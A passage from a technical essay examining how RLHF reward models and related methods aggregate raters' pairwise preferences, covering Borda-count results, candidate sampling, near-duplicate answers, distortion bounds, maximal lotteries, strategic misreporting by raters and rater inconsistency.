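A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one affects how it scores others. Suppose the data contain a thousand rewordings of "Should I lend my brother money?", each with the same three answers, A, B and C, and one rater per pair. If the network scores the answers alike across the rewordings, its loss is the same as for a single prompt with a thousand votes per pair. If A wins 1.10 of its two comparisons on average and B wins 1.45, those are their Borda totals, and B comes first. A network with enough capacity to memorise every prompt could reproduce the individual votes, but it would learn little that carries over to new prompts. The assumption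 of one rater per pair may well describe the data accurately, but the population result still describes what the model generalises from them.

Xiao and colleagues call the agreement "largely incidental", a by-product of limited labelling budgets, and recommend merging votes if developers begin to collect several per pair. They also show that the agreement does not extend to every reasonable condition. If the only three records are that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three scores are equal, although the only available evidence on A and B favours A. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation of why RLHF works well. It shows that the scores fit the recorded choices, but a developer also needs those choices to represent people who were never asked.

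### Who picks the opponents

The language model supplies each answer's opponents in the Borda count, and it does not write them all equally often. The candidate distribution, written $D$, is the distribution from which the developer draws the answers that raters see. Halpern and colleagues give the version of the theorem that includes it. If both answers in each pair come independently from $D$, the fitted scores rank answers by

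$$\mathrm{BC}_D(y) = \sum_{w} D(w)\, P(y \succ w),$$

the chance that a random rater prefers $y$ to a randomly drawn answer. A rival that the model writes often counts for more than one it rarely writes. An answer's own frequency doesn't matter in the same way, because it multiplies every term in that answer's equation and cancels out.

For the hundred raters, write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the shares of A, B and C among the sampled answers. Then

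$$\mathrm{BC}_D(B) - \mathrm{BC}_D(A) = -0.05a - 0.05b + 0.45c = 0.5c - 0.05.$$

B comes first only if C makes up more than 10% of the sampled answers, because B does better than A only in comparisons against C.

One of Riker's worries about voting was control of the agenda. Here the agenda is whatever the language model tends to write, and the developer controls it by choosing the model, the sampling settings and any filter on the answers. These choices can change which answer wins even if nobody intends it, and the winner can differ from one round of training to the next. In the earlier example with equal sampling, B won, and tuning at $\beta = 5$ left C appearing about once in 2,000 answers. If the developer collected a second round of comparisons from that tuned model, C's share would be far below 10%, and the same hundred raters would put A on top.

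The proof of the Borda result fails when the two answers in a pair do not come independently from one distribution, for instance because a developer always compares a new model's answer with an old one's. Each answer then faces its own set of opponents, so the common function that the proof relies on no longer exists. If raters never see A against C, the model can fit the two remaining pairs exactly, with A 0.20 above B and B far above C, so A comes first. If they never see A against B, the model places A 0.20 above C and B far above C, so B comes first. In 2020, Ritesh Noothigattu and co-authors used uneven counts of this kind to show that the fitted order can contradict a consistent set of majorities, as Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) recount in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*.

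### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often write the same answer in many wordings. Suppose a sample of twelve answers to a prompt contains six paraphrases of A, five of B and one of C, and raters are evenly split between paraphrases of the same answer. C's share is one in twelve, about 8%, so A's paraphrases outrank B's. If the model writes a second paraphrase of C, the share rises to two in thirteen, about 15%, and B's paraphrases outrank A's. Developers can delete exact copies, but a paraphrase that swaps two sentences is harder to detect.

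Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a formal requirement for reward models in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. If the developer adds a new answer that is very similar to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and the scores of all the other answers should hardly change. They prove that the standard method of fitting reward models does not meet this requirement.

Their remedy is to reweight the loss. Represent each answer as a point in space, with similar answers close together, and give each answer a weight $w(y)$ equal to the fraction of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other sampled answer. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two weights:

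$$-\sum_{y \neq y'} w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y \succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

The last term is the usual penalty on large scores. Two paraphrases of C share the region that one would occupy alone, so adding the second barely changes C's total influence. The proof assumes that small changes in an answer produce only small changes in its vote shares. The reweighted scores can still be interpreted through average win rates, with the predicted averages tied to weighted averages of the observed rates. When Procaccia and colleagues approximated both methods with neural networks, near-duplicates changed the standard fit significantly more than the reweighted one.

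This solves the problem of counting paraphrases, but the developer must now decide how to represent answers as points and how to measure distance. Those choices affect how much of the space lies closest to C, and therefore how much influence C has. Halpern and colleagues make the same reservation. Two developers with identical votes but different representations could find C on opposite sides of the 10% line.

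### Reward models that cannot score every answer separately

A real reward model computes all its scores from one set of weights, so changing one answer's score changes others too. When scores can be set independently, the Borda count always respects unanimity, meaning that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. This can fail when the scores depend on shared weights.

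Ge and colleagues prove the Borda result for linear reward models, which score each answer by a weighted sum of fixed numerical features. This matches one way of building a reward model, in which a pretrained language model supplies the features and training adjusts only a final layer. Their theorem covers the logistic loss and a broad family of other convex losses. It holds even if every rater's preferences fit a linear model perfectly and every pair is compared equally often.

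A simplified form of their construction has two features, detail and warmth. Three answers have the values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty raters add the two values and prefer the answer with the larger total. The other forty care only about brevity, so they prefer the answer with less detail. The two groups disagree about every pair, so every vote splits 60–40 in favour of the more detailed answer.

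1. With the same split on every pair, the best scores are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.
2. The detail values 2, 1 and 0 are already evenly spaced. The best linear fit therefore gives detail a weight of 0.27 and warmth a weight of exactly zero.
3. Now add a close variant of each answer. The variant of the last answer has slightly less detail and gains one and a half times as much warmth as it loses in detail. The forty prefer it because it is briefer, and the sixty because its total is higher.
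4. If the variants are close enough to the originals, the new comparisons mostly repeat the old ones, and the weights hardly change. The variant has less detail and gets almost no credit for warmth, so the model scores it below the original, against the wishes of all hundred raters.

The unanimous vote has so little effect because the two answers are nearly identical, so a mistake about them adds little to the loss. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. When raters disagree, large weights are penalized because widening a score gap lowers the loss from one group's votes but raises it from the other's. The fit puts its limited weight on the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences between answers, and a unanimous preference about something rare or subtle can get none.

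Ge and colleagues show that a linear model fitted to majority labels recovers a consistent majority ranking when some linear model can express it. But they also prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair must sometimes violate unanimity, so merging votes no longer guarantees that the model respects unanimous preferences, as it does with free scores.

Modern reward models are far richer than a linear function of two features, but Hollender and Kraiczy find that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided the size of the weights is suitably limited. Two features and three raters are enough in both cases. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language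 models.

These results show that failures can occur, but not how common they are. The counterexamples also need more answers as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ carefully placed answers, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A flexible enough model would rank any particular short list correctly. Exact unanimity is also rare among large numbers of raters, so the practical concern is near-unanimous preferences between answers that training does little to separate.

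Hollender and Kraiczy also prove a more hopeful result for linear models. If the differences between compared answers all have the same length and point in all directions equally often, the fitted model respects unanimity, even for pairs that are not in the data, though it can still contradict majorities. They conclude that developers could restore the unanimity guarantee by choosing which comparisons to collect. The outcome would then again depend on the sampling.

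More capacity does not fully solve the problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies models that first convert an answer into a list of features and then score the features. Answers with identical features must get identical scores. In the running example, a model that cannot distinguish A from B scores them equally, so the choice between them depends on the language model's earlier tendencies. If all three answers are equally common, a model that cannot distinguish A from C treats them as one option that loses to B in 72.5% of comparisons, which lowers A's score.

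A reward model's shortfall from a perfect fit has two parts: the information lost when different answers look the same to the model, and the misfit that remains because no single set of scores can match the pooled votes, for example when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Richer features reduce the first part but tend to increase the second, because they reveal disagreements that a coarser model had averaged away. In experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. By the Borda theorem, a larger model gets closer to the Borda ranking, but that ranking is itself a compromise between raters who still disagree.

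### What tuning preserves

The developer then tunes the language model towards high reward scores, and users see only the tuned model. Halpern and colleagues state that even if this tuning reaches its exact optimum, the Borda order holds only for the proportional increase in each answer's probability. An answer with a higher Borda count gets a larger proportional increase, but it may not end up more common than an answer with a lower count.

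Suppose the language model writes A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and the developer draws the candidates from that same model. C's share is above 10%, so B leads, and solving the fitting equations again gives scores of 0 for A, 0.21 for B and −0.62 for C. The tuned model then writes the following mix:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 63% | 26% | 11% |
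| $\beta = 5$ | 51% | 48% | under 1% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 28% | 72% | under 0.1% |

With light tuning, A becomes more common even though B scores higher, because both gain share from C. B overtakes A only when $\beta$ exceeds about 5.3. The model's distribution of answers before tuning thus affects the outcome twice, first by determining which answers are compared and then as the starting point for tuning. Halpern and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the general pattern in which strong tuning concentrates the model's output on a few high-scoring answers and amplifies majority views.

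Xiao and colleagues suggest a milder standard, preference matching. If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the model should give those answers in the same proportions. They prove that a distribution can match every pair only when the votes fit the Bradley–Terry formula. No such distribution exists for the hundred raters. All of them prefer B to C, so C could never appear, but 45 prefer C to A, so C would have to appear almost as often as A.

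### Training directly on comparisons

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves. It might seem to avoid the problem, since there are no scores to aggregate. But DPO uses the same logistic loss, with the score replaced by a quantity computed from the language model:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

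Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before training. An answer scores high if training has made it much more likely. Inverting the formula gives the exact optimum of ordinary tuning, so under ideal conditions the two methods produce the same model.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, adapt the Borda theorem to direct alignment. With unlimited data, the ratios $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rank answers by their Borda count against the sampled alternatives. The ranking therefore still depends on the candidate distribution, and Dong and colleagues find the same trade-off over the richness of features. Identity preference optimisation, a related method, uses the Borda count itself as the objective, whereas the logistic score only gives the same order. In the example with equal sampling,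 B leads A by 0.53 in score but by 0.12 in Borda count, so the same $\beta$ would produce a much smaller shift towards B under identity preference optimisation.

### What developers have disclosed

To work out which rule a given model was trained under, an outsider would need to know how many raters judged each pair, whether the developer merged their votes, and where the answers came from. Little of this is public. The most specific description comes from a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and co-authors at OpenAI, which Xiao and colleagues quote. Each rater ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and the developers split each ranking into every possible pair, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons. All the comparisons from a ranking therefore come from one person, and they cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This makes the data more consistent than the assumption of one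 rater per pair implies.

The two surveys of practice differ on whether labels from several raters are usually merged. Xiao and colleagues treat a single rater per pair as normal, following OpenAI's account of GPT-4, and note that some other studies assume merged labels. Halpern and colleagues describe merging by majority vote as common among prominent deployments. Both may be right about different systems. The works that Halpern and colleagues cite for their claim appeared between 2020 and 2024, so they cannot document models released since.

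The candidate distribution is the hardest part to reconstruct. In the standard account, both answers in a comparison come from the developer's own model after an initial round of training on example answers. This account omits the sampling settings, any filtering of near-duplicates, and whether later rounds used newer models. Even if a developer published every rater's vote on A, B and C, readers could not tell which answer the reward model preferred without knowing whether C made up more than a tenth of the sample.

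## Which raters gain and which lose when their choices are pooled?

Whichever rule the training applies, it uses choices, which don't show how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that builds an AI assistant for high school students applying to college and asks its customers which answers they find more helpful. Some answers describe the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but most of the customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else. The tuned assistant therefore mentions the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, while students who need the grant to afford college lose a lot.

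Suppose that 80% of customers lose 1 unit of worth from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average customer gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, yet 80% of the choices go against showing it. If the only two answers are one with the information and one without, the one without has the higher fitted score, by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Under ideal tuning with $\beta = 5$, and if both answers were equally likely beforehand, the assistant mentions the grant about once in a thousand replies.

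### Why comparisons cannot recover the average

Showing the information is better on average only if the minority gains more than 4. But if raters always choose the answer they prefer, the comparisons are the same whether the minority gains 3 or 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues generalize this into an impossibility result, Theorem 3.4. Their proof uses two answers, one of which is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, the other answer is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, averaging 1. In a second population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, averaging −1. Both populations split evenly on the comparison. Any method that always draws the same conclusion from the same comparisons must therefore rank the answers wrongly for one of the two populations, even with unlimited data.

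Theorem 3.2 shows that the scores rank answers by average worth when hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer. The grant example does not meet this condition, because seeing the information is worth 2.2 less than its average to 80% of customers and 8.8 more than its average to the rest, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everybody.

If raters rated the worth of each answer with a number, an ordinary least-squares fit would recover the average, as Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove. But the numbers would have to mean the same thing for different people, and any rater could gain influence by writing 1,000 instead of 10.

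The Borda count avoids this problem by replacing each rater's valuation with a rank. Proposition 3.5 makes this exact. For equally sampled answers,

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z(u(y,z))\big],$$

where $F_z$ converts a worth into its percentile among all the answers, as judged in context $z$, with ties counting half. So the Borda count is an average of percentiles, while expected utility is an average of the worths themselves. In the grant example, the information is at the 75th percentile for students who gain 10 and at the 25th for customers who lose 1. The two groups are equally far from the midpoint, so the larger one wins.

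With many answers, percentiles compress differences at the extremes. If a rater's valuations follow a bell curve, an answer one standard deviation above that rater's average is at the 84th percentile, and an answer three standard deviations above is at about the 99.9th. The first standard deviation adds 34 percentile points, and the next two together add only 16.

This compression hurts low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Under expected utility, a small group that wants an assistant to insult its opponents would get its way if it wanted this strongly enough. Percentiles give each rater the same total influence, which is the equality that aggregative democrats defend, but they also count an urgent need no more than a strong whim.

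### Compromise answers and bland ones

When there are more than two answers, the outcome depends on more than the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers, which pushes polarizing ones down the ranking. This can help or hurt a minority, depending on which answers it prefers.

Suppose the assistant can leave out the grant, mention it in one line with a link, or explain it in full, and the developer samples the three answers equally often. Suppose also that the majority ranks them in that order and the minority in the reverse order. The one-line answer then always has an average win rate of 50%, while the answer that leaves out the grant has an average win rate equal to the majority's share. The majority's favourite therefore wins however small the majority is.

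But suppose the minority likes the one-line answer best and the full explanation second. With a majority share of $p$, the one-line answer averages $1 - p/2$, which is more than $p$ when $p$ is below two thirds. A minority of more than a third then gets its first choice, even though that answer would lose a head-to-head majority vote against leaving out the grant. Borda can protect a large minority if the majority finds its favourite acceptable. The 20% minority in the original example is still too small.

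The same preference for breadth can also reward blandness. Suppose a hundred raters compare a funny, a solemn and a conventional wedding toast. Forty-eight rank them in the order funny, conventional, solemn, and another forty-eight rank them in the reverse order. The remaining four put the conventional toast first and split evenly over the other two. The conventional toast wins 52% of its comparisons and the others win 49% each, so it gets the highest score even though only four raters ranked it first.

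Whether that is a good result depends again on strength of preference, which these comparisons don't show. If a first choice is worth 10, a second 1 and a last 0, the conventional toast is worth 1.36 on average and each of the others 4.82. If a second choice is worth 9 instead, the conventional toast is worth 9.04 and each of the others 4.98.

### When misreporting pays

Raters who know the rule can gain by answering falsely. In the A, B, C example, A gets the highest score if more than 35 of its 55 supporters claim to prefer C to B. B's supporters cannot retaliate, because they already rank A last.

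Whether the lie is worthwhile also depends on the tuning that follows. With ideal tuning at $\beta = 5$ and equal sampling, the tuned model gives the three answers in these proportions:

| A's supporters who misreport | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 93% | under 0.1% |
| 36 of 55 | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| All 55 | 56% | 15% | 29% |

Suppose A's supporters value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. If 36 of them misreport their preferences, the average value of the model's answers to the whole group rises from 1.07 to 1.41. If all 55 misreport, the average rises only to 1.27, because the model often gives C, the answer they like least. The group would do best if some of them stayed honest, which is hard to arrange among raters who don't know one another.

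With $\beta = 1$, lying leaves A's supporters worse off. They get an average of 1.21 if they all report honestly, 1.12 if 36 misreport and 1.05 if all of them do. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) prove a related general result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that raters' valuations are weighted sums of known features, that raters choose without error, and that users ask the same mix of questions that raters judged. Under these assumptions, a model that chooses between two answers with exactly the probabilities the fit predicts has the same expected effect on everybody's welfare as picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. A rater who lies then only gets a worse result when their own choice is the one followed. The incentive to lie in the A, B, C example therefore comes from sharpening the scores into a near-certain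 winner.

Wojtowicz and colleagues don't consider misreporting a major issue for current chatbots. They expect it to matter more as AI systems make decisions that people openly compete over, such as how to allocate scarce resources. They also describe work by Thomas Kleine Buening and co-authors, who showed that strategic raters can manipulate standard RLHF and proposed an approximately manipulation-proof alternative.

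### When the pool mixes two instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of pooling judgments made under different instructions, using HH-RLHF, which combines helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. They first trained reward models on the original labels, but the prompts indicated which instruction the raters had followed. Most prompts in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, while raters had written most of those in the harmlessness part to provoke bad behaviour. A model could therefore apply each standard to the matching type of prompt, and the disagreement disappeared.

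They therefore used the language model GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction. When GPT-3.5 followed the same instruction as the human rater, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time. They then fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 as a reward model on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both.

The test set had 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a chatbot into producing harmful material. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. The researchers also measured how often each reward model agreed with human raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

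| Training labels | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone almost never scored the harmful reply higher, but it picked the more helpful reply no more often than chance. Pooling restored most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but harmful replies then won a quarter of the comparisons, because a reply that complies with a dangerous request is often the more "helpful" one. This is evidence about pooling deliberately mixed labels, half of them from a machine. It is weaker evidence about deployed chatbots, because the researchers scored existing replies and did not tune a chatbot on the rewards.

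Distributional preference learning, their proposed remedy, can fit its ranges of scores in two ways. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and predicts that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The other version learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores. An answer that wins about half its comparisons against both good and poor opponents fits a single score badly, so training gives it a wide range. The range describes disagreement and would remain even with unlimited data.

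These ranges give a measure of hidden context for a whole dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within an answer's range}}$$

An $r^2$ of 1 means that the answers account for all the variation in worth. With the mean-and-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture without knowing which instruction lay behind any label. A value of 0.6 means little by itself, though, because the two versions gave quite different values for the same data.

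The researchers also used the ranges to make the reward model cautious, by scoring each answer at the bottom 1% of its range instead of at its mean. For the ten-score version, this reduced the harmful replies' win rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing agreement on helpfulness. For the other version, the win rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and agreement fell by two points. When answers were scored at the mean, both distributional models favoured harmful replies more often than the standard model did.

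Scoring an answer by the bottom of its range gives something like a veto to the raters who dislike it most. That is attractive when those raters are worried about dangerous instructions. But in the grant example, they are the 80% who find the information mildly tedious, and the cautious score would count against the grant too. The method can show that raters disagree about an answer, but a person still has to find out why.

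### How much average welfare can be lost

Comparisons cannot always identify the answer that is best on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how bad the result can be using distortion, a concept from social choice theory. Distortion is the highest average utility that any distribution over the answers could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 3 means users could end up with a third of the achievable average utility.

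Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that raters choose with some randomness. Each rater $i$ has their own Bradley–Terry model and chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y)-u_i(y'))\big)$, where $\eta$ measures how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. The randomness helps because raters who hardly care choose almost at random, so their choices partly cancel out.

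In the grant example, suppose the grant answer is worth 1 to the 20% who are low-income students and 0 to everyone else, while every other answer is worth 0.1 to the 80% and 0 to the 20%. With $\eta = 5$, the low-income students pick the grant answer 99.3% of the time and the others pick it 38% of the time. The pooled choices split almost exactly 50–50, even though the average utility is 0.20 for the grant answer and 0.08 for every other answer. The low-income students' preference is ten times as strong as the others', but it moves their choice probability only about four times as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens out.

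If the minority's share is adjusted slightly so that every vote is exactly even, no rule can tell the grant answer from the others. With many answers, a rule can only guess, and it will usually guess wrong. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that if each rater gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

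They also prove that the distortion of the Borda count is at most the square of this number.

| $\eta$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit proved for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable raters make the worst case worse, since their choices reveal less about how much they care. The true figure for Borda may be well below the upper limit. For large $\eta$, Gölz and colleagues show only that it is at least about $\eta$, twice the unavoidable loss.

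### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

The maximal lotteries voting rule achieves the lowest possible distortion. It assigns each answer a probability so that raters would not, on average, prefer any other set of probabilities. These probabilities are an optimal strategy in a game where two players each choose an answer. The player whose answer raters prefer gains the margin of preference, and the other loses the same amount.

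For the 23 voters in the first section, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery handles this cycle, which other methods cannot resolve, by choosing A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. Against this mixture, each answer has an average margin of zero. B, for example, loses to A by 1 vote with probability 3/11 and beats C by 3 votes with probability 1/11, so its expected loss and gain cancel.

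Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and co-authors introduced, trains a language model on the same principle. The model learns, without scores, to produce answers that raters would prefer, on average, to those of any rival model that stays equally close to the starting model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this requirement to stay close does not weaken the method's guarantee.

Standard RLHF can favour a small group of raters at nearly everyone else's expense. Suppose 97% of raters value answer Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3% value only Y, at 1. Suppose also that raters choose according to a logistic model with $\eta = 5$, and that Z makes up 99% of the answers in the comparisons. X beats Z 3.2% of the time and Y beats Z 3.6% of the time, so Y gets a higher score than X. If the model being tuned almost never writes Z and cannot drift far from its starting point,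 tuning can only choose between X and Y, and it moves the model towards Y. The 3% gain and the other 97% lose, even though Y's average utility is 0.03 and X's is 0.19.

In constructions of this kind, the distortion of RLHF grows exponentially with $\eta$. These constructions require the compared answers to come from a very different distribution than that of the model being tuned. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two distributions match.

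A voting rule with a better guarantee for average welfare can still be worse for minorities. The maximal lottery gives all the probability to an option that wins every head-to-head vote. Among the hundred raters, that option is A, which 45 of them rank last. Those 45 do better under the Borda count, which favours B.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticize RLHF and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) for the same flaw. If slightly more than half of the raters prefer one of two answers, NLHF always gives that answer, and so does RLHF if nothing limits the tuning. A tiny change in opinion can therefore completely reverse the outcome.

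### Shares, floors and separate answers

Kim and colleagues propose that the probability of each answer should be at least some fixed fraction of the share of raters who rank it first. Picking a rater at random and giving their favourite answer meets this standard perfectly, but the share who rank each answer first cannot always be worked out from pooled comparisons. The comparisons do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to each of the others, so its share of first places cannot exceed its lowest vote share against any other answer.

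For the original hundred raters, these upper limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and 0 for C. They add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares, and a proportional model would give A 55% of the time and B 45%. For the other hundred raters in the second section, who produced the same reward scores, the limits are 45%, 55% and 10%. These add up to 110%, so the true shares remain uncertain. Kim and colleagues estimate the set of possible shares from the comparisons and choose probabilities that fit it closely. Their rule also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting, and the limit depends on the group's size. Developers can adjust the rule to put more weight on an answer that wins every head-to-head vote.

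Proportionality guarantees that a minority's view appears, but not that it reaches the people who hold it. In the grant example, everybody would get the grant answer 20% of the time, whether or not they need it, so the students who do need it would still miss it in four conversations out of five.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment dataset from each rater's own comparisons of language-model answers, then calculated every rater's welfare under several methods. Some raters were worse off under pooled RLHF than if the model had chosen at random between the two answers. The same was true under the rule that maximises average welfare and the rule that follows a randomly chosen rater.

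They then set a floor on each rater's welfare by giving extra weight to raters who would otherwise fall below it. Average welfare falls as the floor rises. Most of that loss came from protecting a few raters, which greatly reduced everyone else's welfare. The calculation assumes that 15 features can describe each rater's preferences, and the developer must record who made each choice.

Another approach is to give different users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound of Gölz and colleagues to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. The method requires knowing which groups a user belongs to, and it learns from one comparison per rater. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

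If the assistant could identify low-income students and show the grant information only to them, the average gain would rise from 1.2 to 2. But this requires the developer to choose the groups and the users to reveal their income. It also doesn't help with "nosy" preferences, which are about what other people receive, such as a rater's wish that nobody receive bomb-making instructions.

### Asking each rater twice

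Some of the missing information can easily be collected by having each rater compare A with B and A with C and keeping the two choices together. This would distinguish the two pairs of raters whose pooled comparisons are identical. One pair ranks the answers B, A, C and C, A, B, and the other ranks them A, B, C and C, B, A. Nobody in the first pair prefers A to both of the others, while one rater in the second pair does.

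Halpern and colleagues report that, when raters' valuations are weighted sums of known features, a developer with only one comparison per rater cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split between strong opposing preferences. With two comparisons per rater, and under mild further conditions, the developer can work out how the types of rater are distributed and then pursue any measure of social welfare.

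That would let a developer act on distinctions that averages miss. If one answer is worth 2 to everybody and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, both average 2. Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, favours the first. Halpern and colleagues also mention that the time a rater takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is.

Collecting several comparisons from each rater doesn't help unless the method takes into account which comparisons came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to the Borda count and to maximal lotteries when each rater gives two or more comparisons, because both rules ignore this information. In OpenAI's 2022 procedure, each rater ranked several answers, but the developers discarded the same information when they split the rankings into separate pairs.

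All of these methods change how much a preference counts, and none of them gives a rater a reason to revise it. The closest is a rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues call public spirit, under which a person accepts a personal loss if the gain to society is large enough:

$$(1-\gamma)\times\text{personal loss} \le \gamma\times\text{average gain}$$

In the grant example, the 80% lose 1 and the average gain is 1.2, so the rule would allow the information if $\gamma$ is at least 0.45. But the developer sets $\gamma$, and nobody tells the high-income customers what the grant is for or asks whether, knowing that, they would mind a sentence about it.

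## Do raters' choices express settled preferences?

Every rule described so far starts from the raters' choices. When 55 of 100 raters choose A over B, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and the maximal lottery all treat that split as a fact about what people want. But some of the 55 might choose B if they saw the same pair next week, and others might have no view and click only because the task requires it. Elster doubted whether some real preferences deserve to count, whereas here the raters may not have a preference at all.

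### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question at different times often gave barely related answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for settled preferences in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100. The researchers used scores because the widely used pairwise comparison datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same item by one person. Their evidence therefore applies imperfectly to pairwise comparisons, since a rater whose scores vary might still rank two answers the same way each time.

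In PRISM the researchers found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to exactly the same prompt and answer. They sorted the cases by hand:

| Category | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view to report | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
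| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled | The rater has a real view that is not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

A preference that a rater forms while making the comparison still carries some information. A rater could see the Kanye West reply as balanced or evasive, and may care about both qualities but notice only one at a time. A developer can't learn anything about anyone's values from a score for a greeting.

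The table includes only people who contradicted themselves, so it cannot show how common any category is. The researchers also relied on their own judgment of whether a topic gives people anything to have a preference about. They assumed that greetings do not, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude largely follows from that assumption.

It is also unclear how often raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave to closely similar items and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. In their main analysis, the inconsistency rate was 19.9% for PRISM and 35.7% for PluriHarms. In an appendix, they applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger set of PRISM pairs and found a rate of about 55%.

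### Removing the inconsistent raters

Developers could drop unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so changes the majority's harm label for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. They simulated panels of five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

An appendix says that 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half of the raters voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6% figure. The paper also says that filtering shifts average scores by 13 points, but 13.2 is the gap between the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one raises the average by about 6.6 points.

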